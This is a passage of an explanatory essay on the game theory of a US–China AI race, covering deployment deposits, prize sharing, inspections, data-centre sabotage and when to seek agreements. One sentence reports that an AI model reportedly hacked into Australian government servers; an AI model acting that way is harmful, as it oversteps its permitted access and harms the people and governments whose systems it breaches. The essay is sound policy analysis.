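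Ordinary liability fails if a catastrophe leaves no court to collect the money. Tan proposes that developers deposit the money before deployment, either with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. A developer that deploys without an independent safety certificate loses its deposit, whether or not anything goes wrong. If that loss were certain, a deposit of 10 would deter uncertified deployment as much as a penalty of 20 that the leader had only a 50% chance of paying.

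This removes the need for a court after the catastrophe, but the deposit would be impossibly large. At the values used earlier, the deaths of everyone in the United States would be a loss of more than a thousand times the valuation Anthropic hopes to reach. Tan accepts that nobody could post the full amount, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. They might not help much if the winner expected to dominate everyone else, since it could treat the deposit as the price of winning, or take it back. A superpower would also have to trust someone to hold its money. Deposits are therefore more useful for companies under a working government, and for disasters that people survive.

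### Sharing the prize

If the loser gets a share *S* of the prize, players in Tan's model deploy when the planner would if

*S* = (1 − *p*)*D* / (*K* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*).

In the example, the loser needs 45 per cent, or 49.5 per cent if *D* is 100 instead of 10. The greater the danger, the closer the split must be to equal. Unlike the penalty, the split closes the suicide region, because a leader that deploys at a prize of 22 now breaks even.

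Tan suggests a *windfall clause*, an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI. Powell's argument is a serious objection to it, because the winner would have to hand over nearly half the prize just when nobody could force it to.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest that the leader share technology with the laggard instead of money. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, it can stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch. The laggard foresees this and refuses. If the leader instead shares some of its discoveries, the laggard stays close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain. When the stakes are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

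Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Alliances with nuclear powers also helped keep that number low. Critics worry that the civilian help has spread weapons technology. The same worry applies to AI, where a discovery that improves a harmless product may also improve a dangerous one.

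### What inspections can do

Inspections change neither *g* nor *c*, so on their own they help only in a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, countries must also punish the cheating they detect. Suppose that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each month, that countries get the same returns from racing as from pacing until it arrives, and that both would race permanently once either was caught cheating. If *g* is twice *c*, inspectors have to catch a cheat within about six and a half months. If *g* is four times *c*, they have less than three months. A growing prize therefore requires faster inspections as well as larger penalties.

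AI is hard to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), point out that civilian and military AI are often identical, so an inspector who could tell them apart would also learn military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through separate hardware or watermarks.

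The Soviet Union had a similar fear of inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev told an American envoy that inspectors would inevitably spy. The superpowers made progress on agreements that didn't require inspectors on the ground. Each could detect the other's atmospheric nuclear tests, which they banned in 1963, and by 1972 they could count each other's missiles by satellite.

Fearon adds that states rarely bargain seriously over an agreement they couldn't monitor. So the lack of serious negotiations on slowing AI doesn't show that either government dismisses the danger. Each may think it couldn't check what the other was doing.

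### When sabotage is an option

A country can also improve its chances by slowing its rival down. Root begins with a single-round game between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other.

Adding sabotage to Abraham and colleagues' game shows why greater danger may not deter countries from using it. Suppose winning is worth 80 more than losing and both countries are pacing. One could secretly damage the other's data centres at a cost of 2, raising its own chance of being first from 50 to 65 per cent. The higher chance is worth 12, so the net gain is 10. Because the saboteur is still developing AI at a safe pace, it doesn't trigger the catastrophe cost *c*, and sabotage remains worthwhile however large *c* becomes. If both countries sabotage each other, the advantages cancel out and each loses 2.

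In Root's models, accumulating risks make cooperation possible. In this example, those risks would deter the sabotage only if it added to them, perhaps by damaging safety work or starting a war. A pacing agreement would therefore probably need to ban attacks on data centres too.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes sabotage as the deterrent in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the retaliation proposal mentioned earlier. This could support restraint if each side attacked only in response to racing. But in the collection that includes Vaynman and Volpe's paper, Karl Mueller notes that many attacks could be covert, which makes it hard to know whom to punish. A state that misread an ordinary failure as sabotage might retaliate against a rival that had kept the agreement. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint,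 reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

### Acting early or waiting

Nobody can be sure whether the prize or the danger will grow faster in the real race. The best argument for acting early is that waiting too long could do more lasting harm than acting too soon. If the prize is growing faster, countries that wait may permanently lose the chance to make an agreement both sides want to keep. Countries that try too soon and fail can usually try again if the danger is growing faster. Miles Brundage gives another reason to act early under either ordering, which is that fast competition already leads developers to cut corners on safety.

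But a failed agreement isn't free, because a country caught cheating would be harder to trust later, when trust might have been enough.

Waiting could also bring better evidence of where the danger begins and better ways to monitor an agreement, much as satellites made missiles easier to monitor. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk of war comes from a long period when states don't know how close their rivals are to AGI. If so, a faster, more open race might be safer. That argument is weak if competition also makes developers more secretive, because the race would then be faster but no more open. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose leaving the pace of AI alone and making the United States better able to withstand the consequences.

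Governments may be waiting for a frightening accident to make agreement easier. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) describes a small test of whether one would. On the second day of Xi's visit to Washington in September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Trump and Xi still made no commitment to slow down. This fits Tan's prediction that warning shots won't stop the race. But the news came too late to change much at the meeting, and a more destructive incident might have a larger effect.

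Some cooperation doesn't depend on the ordering. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that both countries have an interest in containing AI-enabled cyberattacks before they spread through shared software and supply chains. They could do this without trusting each other or slowing down. Such cooperation barely changes *g*, so it is easy to accept but unlikely to end the race.

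Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Countries could sign it before agreeing on the danger, since the brakes would apply only if the signs appeared. That is probably the best answer to uncertainty about the ordering, provided both sides can see the signs. If they first appeared in a company's unreleased models, its government would have a reason to hide them. The pact would also have to settle in advance what happens to the leading country's advantage, because that country would have the most to lose by stopping.
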